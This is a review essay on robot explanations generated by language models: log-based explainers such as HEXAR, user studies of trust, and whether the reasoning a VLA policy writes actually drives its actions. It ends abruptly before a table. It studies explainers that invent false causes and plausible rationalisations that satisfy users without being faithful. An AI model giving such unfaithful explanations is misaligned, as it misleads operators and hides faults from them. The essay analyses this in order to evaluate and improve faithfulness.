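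A program logs only what its programmer set it to log. If the battery monitor shows its reading on a display without logging it, the person is the only possible cause left in the log. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected questions that indicate how much a robot would have to record. They asked 100 people who had watched or read about household robots at work what they would want to ask, and got 1,893 questions. Only 190, about 10%, were why-questions. People also asked what the robot could do, which requires a list of its capabilities or a model that predicts them. Others were about how well it had done a job, which requires data on its usual performance. People rated questions about potential problems as the most important. A language model can easily write an answer to "What would you do if the lift broke down?", even though a log of past events doesn't contain one.

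Somebody may also alter the log afterwards. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta et al., 2024) describes a "black box" for robots that makes such changes detectable. At set intervals, it stores a proof of the recorded messages on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each block contains a code computed from the block before. An edited message no longer matches its proof, and to change the proof someone would have to change every later block too. An investigator can therefore check whether anyone rewrote the log after a collision. The black box can't supply a message that the robot never wrote, or correct a reading from a faulty battery gauge.

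Raw logs are long and repetitive, so most systems shorten them. The architecture by Fernández-Becerra and colleagues has a module that removes non-essential messages and links related ones. A crude filter could remove the wrong messages from the delivery robot's log. Robots often report their battery level every few seconds in the same words, so a rule against repetition might delete every battery reading and keep the single message about the person. Systems that explain a robot's route as it drives also have to condense images and plans. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* describes a system that combines what a four-legged robot perceived over a short period with a configurable number of upcoming waypoints on its route. Waypoints show where the robot is going but not why. For the delivery robot, the language model would receive a record of the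 person and a list of points leading back down the corridor.

Many systems then retrieve only the messages relevant to the question. A program converts the question and each message into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and picks the messages whose lists are closest to the question's. If a visitor asks, "Why did you turn back when you met that person?", and the program picks two messages, they will probably be "Person detected" and "Delivery cancelled". The question and the evidence then both suggest that the person caused the robot to turn back. A time limit can also exclude the cause. One prompt in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which tested a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen assistant, includes descriptions of what the robot can do and what it has been doing for the past five minutes. With that limit, a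 visitor who asks the delivery robot ten minutes after the event would get an answer based on its time at the dock.

The prompt itself can introduce a false statement. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), a language model receives a caption of the robot's camera image and a summary of a heatmap. The prompt requires one sentence that starts with "I see" and ends with a "random suitable rerouting phrase". The delivery robot might then say, "I see a person in the corridor, so I'm taking another route." The first half depends on the camera, but the model adds the claim about rerouting because the prompt requires it. That claim would be false here, since the robot has given up the delivery.

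Even a model that receives all five messages can pick the wrong one as the cause. The cancellation follows both the person and the low reading, so the order of events in the log doesn't show which one caused it. A model trained on many descriptions of robots stopping for people may well choose the person. Scheltinga and Pek (2024), in *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, point out that language models often can't explain robot logs with consistent quality. They tried to improve the answers with a kind of fine-tuning (further training) that changes only a small part of the model. In some designs, a second model then rewrites the explanation to suit what the user already knows, as in one version in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*. That may make the explanation clearer, but the second model can also drop or change the cause.

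### The first systems, 2023 and 2024

The robotics group at the University of León, which also produced the review of 22 papers, was among the first to try this. In *Using Large Language Models for Interpreting Autonomous Robots Behaviors*, González-Santamarta, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues (2023) sorted robot logs into categories and asked three language models questions about start-up messages, warnings and planning messages. GPT-4 did best, but the models' answers weren't detailed enough to deal with "why" and "how" questions from everyone who might work with the robot.

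The following year, Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Autonomy*, added retrieval, so that the model received only the relevant parts of the log. They tested the system on a navigation task from the European Robotics League, a competition for social robots, and gave technical users a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations. The group has published recordings of such tests. One, listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records a simulated run in which the robot detects a human obstacle. Other researchers can use it to try their own generators on a scene much like the one in the corridor.

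The "black box" came from the same group and was tested in three navigation scenarios. The behaviours to explain included cancelled goals, changes of plan and avoided obstacles. People and a language model both judged the explanations for correctness, accuracy, helpfulness, coherence and user satisfaction. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues cite research in which language models agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time.

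Other teams collected failures whose causes they knew. *REFLECT* (2023), by Liu, Bahety and Song, describes a system that summarises a robot's plan, colour and depth images, and sound at several levels of detail, then prompts a language model step by step. The system checks whether each subgoal of the plan succeeded. If one failed, it prompts the model to identify what went wrong during execution. If all succeeded but the task still failed, it prompts the model to identify what was wrong with the plan. A language planner then uses the explanation to correct the failure. Liu and colleagues compiled a dataset of failed runs in simulation and on a real robot, on which their system did better than several alternatives.

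This summary would leave out the delivery robot's battery, because the robot's plan, images and audio contain no information about it. A check would correctly find that "reach room 214" had failed, but the search for an explanation would then consider the wrong causes.

RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) by Wang, Liang, Dhat and colleagues, also uses data from inside the robot, such as its joint positions. It condenses the data into summaries of key events. To test these summaries, the researchers gave a language model those for a failure and the events before it, and measured how often its explanations matched the known one. They compared RONAR with a version that left out the earlier events, a method that sends all the raw data to the model, and REFLECT. Their robot had no microphone, so REFLECT had to work without sound. The researchers acknowledge that this may have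 hurt its performance on some tasks, so the test doesn't fairly compare the two designs.

*A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports completing every REFLECT task with a planner that checks the conditions before and after each action. It measured completed tasks, whereas REFLECT also scored the explanations. Completing a task doesn't show that a robot can correctly explain its earlier failure, because it may succeed by simply trying again.

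The reference explanations need checking too. For *RoboFAC* (2025), a dataset of robot failures, researchers gave GPT-4o each video with labels for the task, the type of error and the stage at which it occurred, and asked it to write the explanation. The labels specified the type of error, but GPT-4o supplied the details. The researchers also told it to describe the reason in "rich language" and leave out specific numbers. With those instructions, "My battery was at 19%, below the 20% limit" would become something like "My battery was running low", which omits the figure an engineer would need to identify the robot's battery rule.

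### HEXAR: one explainer for each module

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) observe that people ask robots general questions, such as "Why did the robot not go to the kitchen?" rather than "Why did pose estimation fail?", because few people know which modules a robot has. A single language model that reads every log can accept such a question, but it has to find the relevant messages among all the others. An earlier system, RACCOON, narrowed the search by selecting modules first, but one central language model still explained all of them. HEXAR gives each module its own explainer and uses a selector to choose which one answers.

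Love and colleagues built it for a TIAGo, a wheeled robot that helps in a home. The robot has a task planner and four skills, which makes five modules:

- Task planner. A language model receives the user's instruction, the plan, any errors and the status of each skill.
- Navigation. A language model reads the Nav2 logs, after a filter has removed repetitive and irrelevant messages. The prompt contains a list of examples of what can go wrong and how it shows in the logs.
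- Asking a person for help. A causal model generates counterfactual explanations, much like the search through a behaviour tree, and a language model makes them sound more natural.
- Speech. A template reports that the robot ran out of time because its sentence was too long.
- Pizza recommendations. LIME, a method that ranks a model's inputs by how much they mattered to a decision, identifies the most important ingredient.

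The selector first checks the latest plan. If a skill failed, it picks that skill's explainer, and if the plan was invalid, it picks the planner's. If it finds neither problem, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question. The selector also passes along the task, the status of each skill and the relevant time period.

The researchers staged 20 situations. Eight involved asking for help, six navigation, four planning, one speech and one pizza. They created these by lowering time limits, putting obstacles in the robot's way and replacing good plans with bad ones. They ran each situation with three versions of the user's instruction, which gave 60 recordings. They then asked three questions about each recording, from "What happened?" to more specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?", for a total of 180 combinations of recording and question.

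HEXAR and two baselines answered all 180 questions. The "end-to-end" baseline gives one language model all the logs and settings that HEXAR uses. The "all components" baseline uses HEXAR's five explainers but runs all of them for each question. A language model then combines their answers, with instructions to select only what is relevant. All three systems used the same fairly small language model, phi4, set to give the same answer whenever it got the same input.

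Each explanation received two marks:

- R is 1 if the explanation contains the true root cause, and otherwise 0.
- F is 1 if it contains any false information about the failure or the task, and otherwise 0.

The combined score, called explanation accuracy in the paper, is R × (1 − F). It is 1 only for an explanation that includes the cause and contains no false statements. Three of the paper's authors marked the explanations independently without knowing which system had written them. They disagreed on about 1% of the marks, which they settled by majority.

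| | HEXAR | All components | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause named | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| False information present | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Cause named and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Cause named, but something false added (calculated) | 4% | 25% | 7% |
| Cause missed and something false stated (calculated) | 3% | 7% | 21% |
| Mean runtime in seconds | 1.73 | 10.05 | 7.86 |

The two baselines have almost the same combined score but make different errors. The end-to-end model missed the cause in more than a quarter of cases, and in those cases it usually also stated something false. When all five explainers ran, the explanations nearly always included the true cause, but a quarter of them also included a false statement.

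In one situation, similar to the delivery robot's, the TIAGo did not fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous driving. HEXAR gave the charger as the reason. The "all components" version did too, but it also said, incorrectly, that the plan was wrong because it had skipped the trip to the kitchen. Love and colleagues found that the planner's explainer often invented such faults and that the combining model then repeated them. The question "Why didn't you bring it?" can prompt an explainer to produce a fault even if its own module worked perfectly. HEXAR avoids most of these errors by not sending the question to the planner's explainer in such cases.

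This makes the selector crucial, and in the test it chose correctly 179 times out of 180 (99.4%). The one error involved a plan that left out driving to the living room to deliver a book. When someone asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?", the selector sent the question to the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information. This error was harmless, but an explainer that guessed would have done more harm.

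The test was easy for the selector because most of the staged situations had only one thing go wrong, and the skill that failed was often also the place to look for the cause. Love and colleagues acknowledge that the explainers in this version depended little on one another. In the delivery robot, the battery rule belongs to the behaviour tree, but the visible result is a drive to room 214 that ended early. If the software reports this as a failed navigation skill, HEXAR's first rule will choose the navigation explainer, whose log may contain the person but not the battery.

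The 180 cases are also weaker evidence than 180 independent cases would be. They consist of 20 situations with nine variations each, and a model that misunderstands a situation may do so in all nine. HEXAR's roughly 13 inaccurate explanations could come from as few as two situations. The paper's significance tests treat the cases as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of the differences. The ranking would very likely hold under a stricter test because the gap is 26 or 27 percentage points, but HEXAR's 93% accuracy isn't a reliable estimate for another robot.

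The figures also don't show that language models in general have become good at reading logs. The end-to-end baseline was competitive in planning and navigation, where HEXAR's own explainers are language models. It did worst in the eight situations that involved asking a person for help. For those, HEXAR used a causal model of the skill, and the language model only had to reword the causal model's findings. Love and colleagues describe the list of examples in the navigation prompt as exhaustive, so the six test situations were presumably among them. If so, the model had to recognise a familiar fault rather than diagnose a new one.

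### Wording taken from an ontology

In another design, a program finds the reason and the language model only rewrites it. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores what the robot knows in an ontology, a formal store of facts with rules for deriving new ones. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Plan X is more expensive than Plan Y". The program selects the facts that distinguish two plans and joins them into a text, which the language model then rewrites.

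They tested this on a robot arm that works with a person to inspect cases for computer drives. The team recorded 18 rounds of 12 cases each. For every round, the program calculated the number of inspections, the total time and a "cost", which was the number of times the robot was unsure and left a case for the person. To classify each value as typical or atypical, the program sorted each measure's 18 values and found the shortest interval that contained at least 68% of them, or 13 values. A round counted as typical only if all three of its values fell within their intervals.

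The logic therefore guarantees that "typical", "cheaper" and "faster" follow from the stored numbers by fixed rules, but not that the numbers are right. The rewriting has a weaker safeguard, a prompt that tells the language model to shorten the text, use easier language and keep the meaning. No later step compares the result with the ontology, so the system wouldn't catch the error if the model swapped two numbers. In the paper's example, the model turns a stiff list of facts into four short sentences and keeps every number intact.

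The 18 rounds form 153 pairs, and Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues generated texts for every pair at three levels of detail. They counted the words in each text and calculated a standard readability score, which rises as words and sentences get shorter.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words before rewriting | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Words after rewriting | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| Readability before | 87.0 | 67.6 | 48.2 |
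| Readability after | 86.3 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| Similarity of the two texts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

At the highest level of detail, a text that would take 12 minutes to read aloud shrank to less than one minute. The rewritten texts are also clearly more fluent. For one pair of plans, however, the method produced a 941-word text, mostly bullet points, with a readability score of −147. The next-lowest score was 56, so this was a rare failure, but Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues advise users to inspect the texts first. Generating an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is too slow for conversation.

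The similarity score is meant to show that the meaning survived, but it can't do that. The program counts how often each word occurs in the two texts, leaving out very common ones such as "and" and "the". If aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of word i in the original and the rewritten text, the score is

S = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Word order does not affect this formula's result. "I turned back because my battery was low, not because a person was there" and "I turned back because a person was there, not because my battery was low" contain the same words, so S is 1, the highest possible value, although the second gives the wrong cause. A faithful paraphrase in different words would score lower. The researchers also read the texts for unexpected content and format, but they did not count missing or wrong facts.

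They then asked the model to shorten its texts further, as a user might. At the highest level of detail, the average length fell from 121 to 61 words and the similarity from 0.79 to 0.71. They conclude that the shorter texts kept the core meaning. These figures can't show which facts were dropped, and the cause of the event being explained could be among them.

The ontology also does not record why the robot acted. A behaviour tree runs the task, and the program calculates the cost and the classification from recordings afterwards, so "Plan X is a typical plan" can be true without having caused anything the robot did. The design would suit the delivery robot better if the behaviour tree added a fact such as "Retreat 7 – was started by – battery rule" when it acted. The language model would then have a recorded cause to put into words, though somebody would still have to check that the rewritten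 text included it.

### What a known cause can test

Staged faults let researchers compare an explanation with a known correct answer, which user ratings don't. In HEXAR's test, a confident, well-written explanation gets no credit if it names the wrong cause. The second mark is just as valuable, because without it the "all components" baseline would seem nearly as good as HEXAR (92% against 97%). Many of the situations also look alike to a bystander, so a generator can't pass by guessing from what is visible. For example, the TIAGo fails to drive off both when its joystick is on and when it is plugged in.

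Staged tests contain few kinds of fault, usually one at a time, so the only unusual event in the log is a good guess at the cause. Cases are harder when the log contains two plausible causes and the controller acted on only one. These tests also include few cases where nothing went wrong. Two of HEXAR's 20 situations were normal operation, while a robot in a real home would operate normally for most of the day. A generator that tends to invent faults in good plans would have many more opportunities to do so in a home than in the test.

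A correct answer also leaves open how the generator reached it. Suppose a language model explains the delivery robot's retreats with "My battery was low" because robots that drive to their docks usually need charging. In every retreat that the battery caused, this guess is right. It earns the same marks as a sentence that a program built from the branch that ran. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing the record and asking again:

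| Record given to the model | Answer based on the record | Answer based on common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Battery readings intact, last one 19% | "My battery was at 19%." | "My battery was low." |
| Battery readings deleted | "I have no record of the reason." | "My battery was low." |
| Battery readings changed to 60% | Does not blame a low battery | "My battery was low." |

HEXAR's evaluation did not include such a comparison. It would be useful for showing whether the text depends on the record, but it would not show whether the text depends on the decision. Engineers could switch off the battery rule and leave on the rule about people who block the robot's way. With a person in the way and the battery at 19%, the log might contain the same kinds of message as before: a person, a low battery reading, a cancelled delivery and a new goal. This time the robot would have cancelled the delivery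 because of the person, so a model that read the log carefully and reported the low battery would be wrong. To explain both cases correctly, the model needs a message from the behaviour tree that identifies the rule that fired.

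## What studies with users show

Most people who hear a robot's explanation can't check which rule produced its decision. Experiments with users therefore measure whether people like the explanation, trust the robot more, understand it, or perform better. The earliest of these experiments deliberately used explanations that left out how the robot made its decision.

### Explaining a move as if a person had made it

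In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues wanted a program to explain a computer agent's move the way a person would if they had made it. They called such an explanation a rationalisation. Their agent played Frogger, an arcade game in which the player crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs.

Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers used these to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces a fitting sentence for each situation and move, and trained a neural network on its output. The network received the move and the board before and after it. In new situations, its sentences matched the grammar's rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. This accuracy measures how well the sentences agree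 with what human players would say. The network did not receive the values the agent used to choose its moves.

The researchers then asked 53 adults to imagine living under a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. The three robots behaved identically and differed only in how they expressed themselves. One gave rationalisations, such as needing to wait patiently for a break among the boulders. Another announced each action ("I will move right"), and the third displayed utility values, which rate how good a move is. After watching each robot succeed and fail, participants ranked the robots by how satisfying they found what each one expressed. The rationalising robot came first, the announcing one second and the numerical one last, and the difference between each pair was statistically significant.

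People were most satisfied with text from a generator that had no access to the agent's reasons, and least satisfied with the numbers, which were probably closest to those reasons. An explanation can therefore satisfy people without being faithful. One participant praised the first robot for showing "what it's doing and why", although its sentences were modelled on other people's reasons for their own moves. But the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a false explanation to a true one, because none of the robots gave a faithful reason in ordinary words.

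Ehsan and colleagues defend such texts by comparing them to how people explain themselves. People don't always have conscious access to their reasons, and when pressed they make up plausible ones, which others accept as some insight into their minds. A program that does the same is easy for non-experts to follow, may create rapport and is fast enough to use in real time. The researchers accept that this sacrifices some accuracy, and say other methods may have to supplement it when someone needs a deeper explanation.

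That argument is reasonable for a game but less convincing for the operator Ehsan and colleagues also have in mind, who needs the actual reason for a failure in order to retrain the agent or report a bug. They proposed adding increasing amounts of error to the texts to find out when people lose confidence, but left that to future work.

### How many reasons, and in what detail

Operators of underwater vehicles can't watch their robots, and the data they receive is limited and often unreliable. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) built explanations for these operators. They had an expert watch recorded missions and say aloud why the vehicle was doing what it did, then turned the remarks into a decision tree. When an operator asks in a chat window why the vehicle is spiralling up, a program compares the tree with the state and history of the mission and lists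 the possible reasons, each with high, medium or low confidence. The wording comes from templates because customers in the military and the energy sector prefer to avoid variation.

This works with any controller because the program never reads it. The decision tree is in effect a hand-built surrogate model, and its reasons are only as faithful as the expert's understanding of the vehicle.

The test compared three versions of the explanations. A brief reason would be "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix", while the detailed one adds that this happens at the start of a survey to improve the data. The 21 participants all worked on software for such vehicles. Seven people saw each version, and all of them watched the same three mission videos.

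| Average rating | All reasons, detailed | One reason, detailed | All reasons, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (of 7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (of 7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Satisfaction (of 7) | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust | 77% | 68% | 72% |

The brief list of all reasons scored significantly higher on both ratings of understanding, and no other differences were statistically significant. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the details were redundant for specialists, who had rated their prior understanding above 6 out of 7. They cite an earlier study of song recommendations in which people without special training did best with explanations that were both complete and detailed. A visitor who meets a robot in a corridor may be more like those people than like the specialists.

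The significance tests are weaker than they look. The reported test statistic for the two ratings combined is 17.8, which by this report's calculation is about the maximum for 21 people in three equal groups and would require almost no overlap between the groups. The groups overlapped considerably, so the test must have treated several ratings by the same person as if they came from different people. The ratings also measure perceived understanding, since nobody asked the participants to predict what a vehicle would do.

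In one video, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first question and the second. People who received only one reason saw the system give a different answer the second time, which the researchers think may explain that group's lower trust. People who received the longer list had seen both reasons from the start. Listing several reasons with confidence levels is accurate when the program can't determine which is right. But the delivery robot's behaviour tree records which rule fired, so answering "a person or my battery" would leave out something the robot could have reported.

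In *Templated vs. generative* (2024), LeMasurier and colleagues compared explanations built from templates with explanations written by a language model, for a robot controlled by a behaviour tree. Templates may be easier to understand, as they were in the user study that Love and colleagues cite. If both explanations report the same failed condition, the easier one is better. But ratings for ease of understanding won't reveal whether the generated explanation also adds a false detail, as some did in the HEXAR test.

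### Feeling sure and being right

People who work alongside a robot for weeks have time to form beliefs about it, including wrong ones. *Dynamics of mental models* reports on a wheeled robot that patrolled a rehabilitation unit for mostly elderly patients day and night for five weeks. It entered 7,656 rooms and alerted staff by phone when it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part in the study.

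Participants repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as what it does after a closed-door alarm and how it detects a standing person. After each answer, they rated how sure they were. The share of correct answers measured their objective understanding, and their confidence measured their subjective understanding, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With five options per question, guessing would give an objective score of about 0.2. The two scores are not directly comparable, so the researchers looked at whether they rose together.

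A hands-on tutorial explained the answers to some of the questions but not to others. Nineteen people answered both before and after it.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Topics it covered: right answers | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Topics it covered: confidence | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Topics it left out: right answers | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Topics it left out: confidence | 0.16 | 0.41 |

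The tutorial taught people what it covered, but it also made them much more confident about topics it didn't cover. The small rise in correct answers on those topics could easily be due to chance.

During the deployment, people who had spent longer logged in to the robot's app were also surer of their answers, even about features they had had no opportunity to learn about (a correlation of 0.30). Those with more hours gave fewer right answers about these features (a correlation of −0.40). The researchers attribute this to counterintuitive robot behaviour combined with a lack of corrective feedback. Many participants who said they were moderately sure of an answer also said they had guessed it.

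The correlations rest on 67 questionnaires, several of them from the same people, and time logged in is a rough measure of use. Comparing staff by weeks worked instead of time logged in gave trends in the same direction for confidence, but none was statistically significant. The tutorial result is firmer than these correlations. The earlier research that the paper reviews is mixed. One study found that a subjective measure of explainability rose with an objective one, but in another the two tended to move in opposite directions.

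When the robot raised certain alerts, staff could press an "explain me more" button to get a fixed text for that type of alert. One text explained that the robot had assumed a door was closed because it found no path into the room. That explanation is accurate even if the door was open, as is the delivery robot's "my map marks the doorway as blocked". Everybody had the same button, so the study can't show whether such explanations make people's confidence match their knowledge more closely. It does show how scores on a questionnaire that asks only whether people understand the robot can rise when they have learned nothing.

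### Explanations for someone who can't see

People who can't see the obstacle depend even more on what the robot says. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, a four-legged robot guide dog led 12 people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. While they walked, a language model produced spoken comments of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

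Each person made six trips, two with each of three versions of the robot's comments. In the first version, the model received only the detected obstacles and the robot spoke every three seconds. The second added the planned route. The third also included the route, but it used a longer history of camera images and the robot spoke every two seconds. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.30 with the first version, 3.74 with the second and 3.26 with the third. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the second and third versions was statistically significant. Trust was also higher with the second version than with the third (3.81 against 3.49), but that difference was just short of statistical significance. Because those two versions also differed in camera history, the result can't be attributed to how often the robot spoke.

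Satisfaction and trust had a correlation of 0.949, and the researchers conclude that better explanations are critical for trust. The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because the same people filled in both scales directly after each walk and the trust scale also contained items about communication. Anyone who enjoyed the walk would probably have rated both highly.

In the two versions that included the route, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and one participant was less satisfied after noticing this. Even so, one of these two versions received the highest satisfaction ratings. The object detector also missed walls and support beams, and a few people had minor collisions. Both blind or visually impaired participants still trusted the comments because they sounded definite, and one said of the robot, "it wasn't guessing". However, a language model can announce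 a false turn as firmly as a real one.

Participants could feel through the harness whether the robot made the movement it had announced, and they reported more trust when it did. The reason for a movement is harder to verify. Someone in an eye mask can feel the robot move right but can't tell whether it moved because of a chair. The study measured satisfaction and trust, but not whether people could predict the robot's movements or walked more safely.

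### What people ask and what they expect to hear

Designers also need to know when people want an explanation. In earlier work, Wachowiak and colleagues found that people often want one after an unexpected event or a breakdown in the interaction, such as a robot error, uncertainty or a poor choice of action. In their later collection of 1,893 questions for household robots, what people asked varied with what they had seen. Details of what the robot had done accounted for 36% of questions from people who had read a short report of its day, but 16% from people who had watched a video. An operator who returns after a shift has ended is more like the readers, and so may ask more about these details than a bystander who saw the robot at work.

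People's questions also varied with their experience of robots. About 23% of novices' questions were about details of the task, compared with 16% of those from more experienced people. Novices also asked more often about the surroundings, such as whether any food had expired, while experienced people asked more often about possible problems and how the robot made decisions. Only 24 of the 100 participants were in the experienced group.

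Why-questions ranked second to last in importance, at 3.58 out of 5, while questions about potential problems ranked highest, at 4.01. People may still care about causes, since most of the videos showed the robot doing its job and gave viewers little reason to ask why it acted as it did. Someone who sees a delivery robot leave with an undelivered parcel has more reason to ask. Participants also never received answers, so their ratings reflect only how important they thought it was that a robot could answer their questions.

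The high rating for questions about potential problems also matters for faithfulness. Many of these questions are about what the robot would do in another situation, for example if it dropped a piece of clothing, and a false reason for one event can lead to wrong answers about others.

Only 28% of the why-questions named an alternative, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" For the others, the robot has to infer the alternative. It must also handle questions about its feelings, such as whether it enjoyed the task. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a survey by the UK AI Security Institute in which 61% of participants thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable.

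A robot's appearance can influence the reasons people expect it to give. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. One looked like a machine with an arm, one was a small humanoid and one closely resembled a woman. Participants read about household chores the robot had done and wrote the explanations they would expect from it, 1,800 in all.

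Most explanations attributed some mental capacity to the robot, such as perceiving, wanting or knowing. This was true of 64% of explanations for the machine-like robot, 72% for the humanoid and 74% for the most human-like one. The correlation with appearance was weak (0.176), and the researchers did not correct for the many correlations they tested. People were also less likely to expect a human-like robot to refer to a user's instructions, and more likely to expect the machine-like one to mention its sensors. Only four explanations mentioned feelings.

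The high shares depend partly on a broad definition. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as a sign of perception, so "There was a person in the corridor" would also count as attributing a mental capacity to the delivery robot. The study covers what people expect, which may differ from what they would prefer or find useful. Even so, designers may be tempted to match a robot's explanations to its appearance. The same behaviour tree could run in all three robots and send each one home at the same battery level, so giving a different reason for each would meet expectations but make the explanations less faithful. Kopecka and Such suggest that less human-like explanations might instead help when people overestimate a robot's abilities.

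### Whether more trust means a better explanation

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of AI systems in general. Their main estimate of the correlation between explainability and trust is 0.196, which they call "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. A correlation of that size means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied between studies more than chance would explain. Based on the reported spread, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.38 (calculated here).

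People evidently also trust a system for reasons other than its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. Participants appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mostly because researchers, not a company, had made it.

Even a stronger correlation would not show that the explanations were good. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and warn that people may trust an untrustworthy system. They quote Rudin and colleagues, who argue that interpretable models may create distrust and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". On this view, an explanation should lower trust when the robot is wrong.

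An invented example shows why average trust is a poor measure. An operator reviews 20 decisions by a robot, 15 right and 5 wrong, and accepts or overrules each one.

| | Right decisions accepted (of 15) | Wrong decisions accepted (of 5) | All accepted | Operator's correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| Persuasive explanation | 14 | 5 | 19 | 14 |
| Revealing explanation | 13 | 1 | 14 | 17 |

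With the persuasive explanation, the operator accepts 19 decisions instead of 15 but is no better at judging them. The revealing explanation slightly reduces acceptance, but the operator makes three more correct judgements.

A faithful explanation can reveal an error in this way. If a faulty gauge sends the delivery robot home ten minutes after a full charge, "My battery reading was 19%" would make an attentive operator suspicious. The false explanation "A person was in my way" would leave the operator still trusting the robot and unaware of the faulty gauge.

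None of the four robot and agent experiments with detailed results above tested this by comparing users' trust in right and wrong cases.

| Study | What it measured | Did anything go wrong? | Trust compared between right and wrong cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsan and colleagues | Satisfaction | Agents failed in half the videos | No |
| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues | Satisfaction, trust, perceived understanding | The likeliest reason changed in one video | No |
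| *Dynamics of mental models* | Perceived and objective understanding | Some alerts reported robot failures | No |
| *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* | Satisfaction, trust | The robot announced turns that did not exist | No |

The guide-dog study came closest, but its false announcements were accidental, and the analysis did not treat the walks where they occurred separately. None of the four studies measured performance, such as whether people stepped in at the right moment.

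Research on trust repair starts from a robot's error but usually aims to win trust back. Wachowiak and colleagues cite work by Esterwood and Robert, who found that explanations repaired trust more effectively in people who already had positive attitudes towards robots. Esterwood and Robert suggest that an explanation gives these people a justification for keeping their good opinion. Whether they should keep it depends on whether the robot will repeat the error.

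## Whether a learned policy's written reasoning drives its actions

Whether a robot will repeat an error depends on what caused the error. An engineer can look up the cause in a behaviour tree, but a learned policy contains no readable rule. Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) write a chain of thought before they act, usually a few sentences about the scene and the next step. Because the same network writes the text and moves the robot, the text may explain the robot's actions better than an account that a language model writes afterwards from the log, but only if the text influences the movement.

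### How text and movement are connected

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, describe a policy of the same name that controls a robot arm. It receives camera images and an instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and first writes its reasoning word by word. It then computes the next ten movements together, using the images, the instruction and the text. After ten steps it looks again and writes new text. In symbols,

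P(A, R | V, L) = P(A | V, L, R) × P(R | V, L)

where V stands for the images, L for the instruction, R for the reasoning and A for the actions. The text R is among the inputs to the actions, so it can influence them. But V and L are inputs too, and the network may get everything it needs from those.

Training both parts together does not settle which inputs the network uses. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give the training objective for a similar model as a weighted sum:

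loss = λ_text × text loss + λ_action × action loss

The text loss falls as the model's text gets closer to the example text, and the action loss falls as its movements get closer to the demonstration. Neither loss measures whether the movements depend on the text. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot on recordings in which a person blocks the corridor, the text is "A person is in the way, so I will turn back", and the robot turns back. The network can learn to turn in response to the words "turn back" or to the image of a person. The loss is equally low either way, because the text always matches the image in the recordings.

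The example texts also come from models rather than from the demonstrators. Yin and colleagues had a large vision-language model describe the moments when the gripper opened or closed, and trained a smaller model to describe the frames in between. A policy that imitates these texts learns to write another model's interpretation of what the movement was for, rather than the demonstrator's own reasons.

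In 2018, before VLAs existed, Kim and others tied a driving model's explanations to the image regions that its controller attended to. This makes it harder for an explanation to cite something the controller ignored. But one region can contain both a pedestrian and a traffic light, and attention to the region doesn't show which of them made the car brake. A chain of thought allows a more direct test, because researchers can rewrite it before the robot moves.

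### Changing only the text

In an intervention test, researchers hold the images and the instruction fixed, replace the text, and let the policy compute its movements again. They can compare the movements directly or run the task to the end and calculate

effect of the edit = success rate with the original text − success rate with the edited text

For a delivery robot that has just met a person in the corridor, the results might look like this:

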